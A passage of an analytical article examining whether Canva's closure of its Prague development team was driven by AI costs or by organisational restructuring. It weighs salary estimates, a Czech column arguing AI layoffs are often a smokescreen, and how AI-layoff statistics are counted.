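In August, the Australian Financial Review described Canva in a headline as having an "AI bill shock", according to The Next Web's *Canva’s backers cut $7.1bn from its valuation*. Quartz reported that Canva had also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on AI and acquisitions. Sedlák's claim that the company needed capital was therefore reasonable, even though Canva described itself as profitable.

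The worldwide restructuring could have freed a large sum for processors and model training. If 1,000 of the 1,271 affected staff left, and each had cost Canva $150,000 a year, the company would save $150 million a year, or about 4% of its revenue. Canva has not published how many staff left or what each cost, but similar assumptions would also give a large saving.

Prague would contribute very little of it. If all 50 people earned 140,000 crowns a month, the middle of the range in an old Canva advertisement for a technical lead, their salaries and the employer's social and health insurance would cost about 112 million crowns a year, or a little over $5 million at around 21 crowns to the dollar. That is half a day's revenue for Canva. Because the advertisement is old, the real figure may be higher, but even double would be only a day's revenue. Six months' pay for everyone who left would also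 use up more than a third of the first year's saving.

Developers in Prague generally earn much less than those in Sydney, so a company that mainly wanted to save money would have a reason to keep them. Moving the work to Australia with the same number of people would cost more, so Canva saves money only if it does less of the work or does it with fewer people.

The unit's main product also had little to do with the AI bill. A mockup made from a 3D template in WebGL uses the graphics processor in the customer's computer, so a thousand more mockups cost Canva almost nothing. Some Prague projects, such as turning a flat picture into a 3D model, would have needed expensive processors in a data centre, but Canva has not published what they cost. By August, Canva had cut the cost of an AI task by nearly 90%, so the pressure from AI costs was easing before the closure.

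### Reorganisation without AI

Perkins's stated reasons were that Canva had three groups handing work to one another, too many layers of management, and people spread across 37 countries. These reasons would make sense at a company that had never used AI. In *Propouštění kvůli AI je mnohdy clona* ("AI layoffs are often a smokescreen"), a column that also appeared on Lupa.cz, Koutský argues that cuts blamed on AI are often a correction after years of careless hiring.

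According to Koutský, very low interest rates during the pandemic let technology companies hire people they didn't need yet, partly to keep them from competitors and partly to show investors growth. When borrowing became expensive, investors wanted profit instead. Admitting to overhiring would have put the share price and executives' own bonuses at risk, whereas blaming AI made the same cuts look forward-thinking.

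The column's main evidence comes from Layoffs.fyi, a website that tracks technology job cuts. The largest wave came in the first quarter of 2023, when nearly 170,000 people lost their jobs, before companies had widely adopted generative AI. Koutský goes too far in calling this definitive proof that AI is often an excuse added afterwards. The figures show that technology companies can make enormous cuts without AI, but not why a particular company cut jobs three years later, when much better AI was available.

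Koutský also accepts that AI is replacing some call-centre staff and junior programmers, and cites the Swedish payments company Klarna as a mixed case. Its chief executive announced that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 operators, but Klarna had hired fewer people to replace those who left rather than dismissing 700 of its own employees overnight.

Parts of this account fit Canva, whose staff had grown by as much as 50% a year before Obrecht slowed hiring to 5%. But Canva was profitable throughout, so it depended less on cheap money than many startups, and it made no large job cuts in 2023. Perkins also did not use AI as an excuse in her note. If she was correcting earlier overhiring, she described it as an organisational problem.

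If reorganisation was the cause, one would expect Canva to close the whole Prague site however well its product was doing, offer some people a move and give the work to another team. Nearly everyone received notice at once, which fits this explanation, but whether the other parts hold is unknown.

Reorganisation also explains the August job advertisement better than competition does. If people had been abandoning mockups for months, the unit's managers would have seen it in their figures and had little reason to hire. If Canva was instead planning to concentrate its teams, perhaps only a few executives in Sydney knew, and managers in Prague went on recruiting as usual.

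AI still played a part in the decision to reorganise. Perkins linked the restructuring to slower growth, and the cost of AI features and competition from ChatGPT had both contributed to the slowdown. Many of the problems she described had existed for years, and Canva had tried to fix them before without cutting a fifth of its jobs or asking people to move. AI probably made the company willing to do something more drastic. That helps to explain why the restructuring came in 2026, but not why Canva chose to end software development in Prague.

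### Counting layoffs blamed on AI

The best-known statistics on AI layoffs rely on the reasons employers or reporters gave. ComSoc's *184K global tech layoffs in 2025 to date* (2025) repeats a count of more than 184,000 technology jobs cut worldwide by October 2025, of which 50,184, or 27.3%, were linked directly to companies' use of AI and automation. Intel accounted for 33,900 of the total and cited costs and restructuring after years of technical and financial trouble.

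A percentage like 27.3% depends on how someone classified each announcement. SUSE's cut would count as an AI layoff based on the company's statement, but might not based on Lupa.cz's suspicion about the sale. Canva's would count based on Lupa.cz's headline, but not based on Perkins's note.

Hiring data avoid some of this problem because they don't depend on anyone stating a motive. Schön (2026), in *AI začala brát práci mladým*, reports on an American study that found 19% fewer junior positions in some professions. Schön also observes that the largest technology companies were cutting staff costs to pay for AI infrastructure, which is different from replacing people with AI. Brandsit's *IT jobs*, an article on a Polish trade site, similarly concludes from American data that AI was keeping young people out of jobs by reducing recruitment, not by causing mass layoffs among them. The Czech figures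 from Alister show a similar decline in recruitment but don't isolate AI as the cause.

Announcements can also give a misleading picture of the whole market. The Israel Innovation Authority's *High-Tech Employment Survey* (2026) notes a recent increase in reports of layoffs and closures at Israeli technology companies, but official statistics showed about 15,000 vacancies in February 2026 and rising employment in the industry. Israel's technology industry is much larger than the Czech one, so these figures don't show that Czech programmers are equally safe.

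To test whether AI caused a particular cut, researchers would need to know which tasks the dismissed people had done, how much of that work AI did afterwards, and whether the company hired others to do it. Outsiders can at least watch Canva's job advertisements. If Canva recruits 3D designers and graphics engineers in Sydney in 2027, it will have moved the Prague work rather than handed it to AI. If it recruits nobody, either AI has taken over much of the work or Canva has stopped doing it, and the advertisements alone won't show which.
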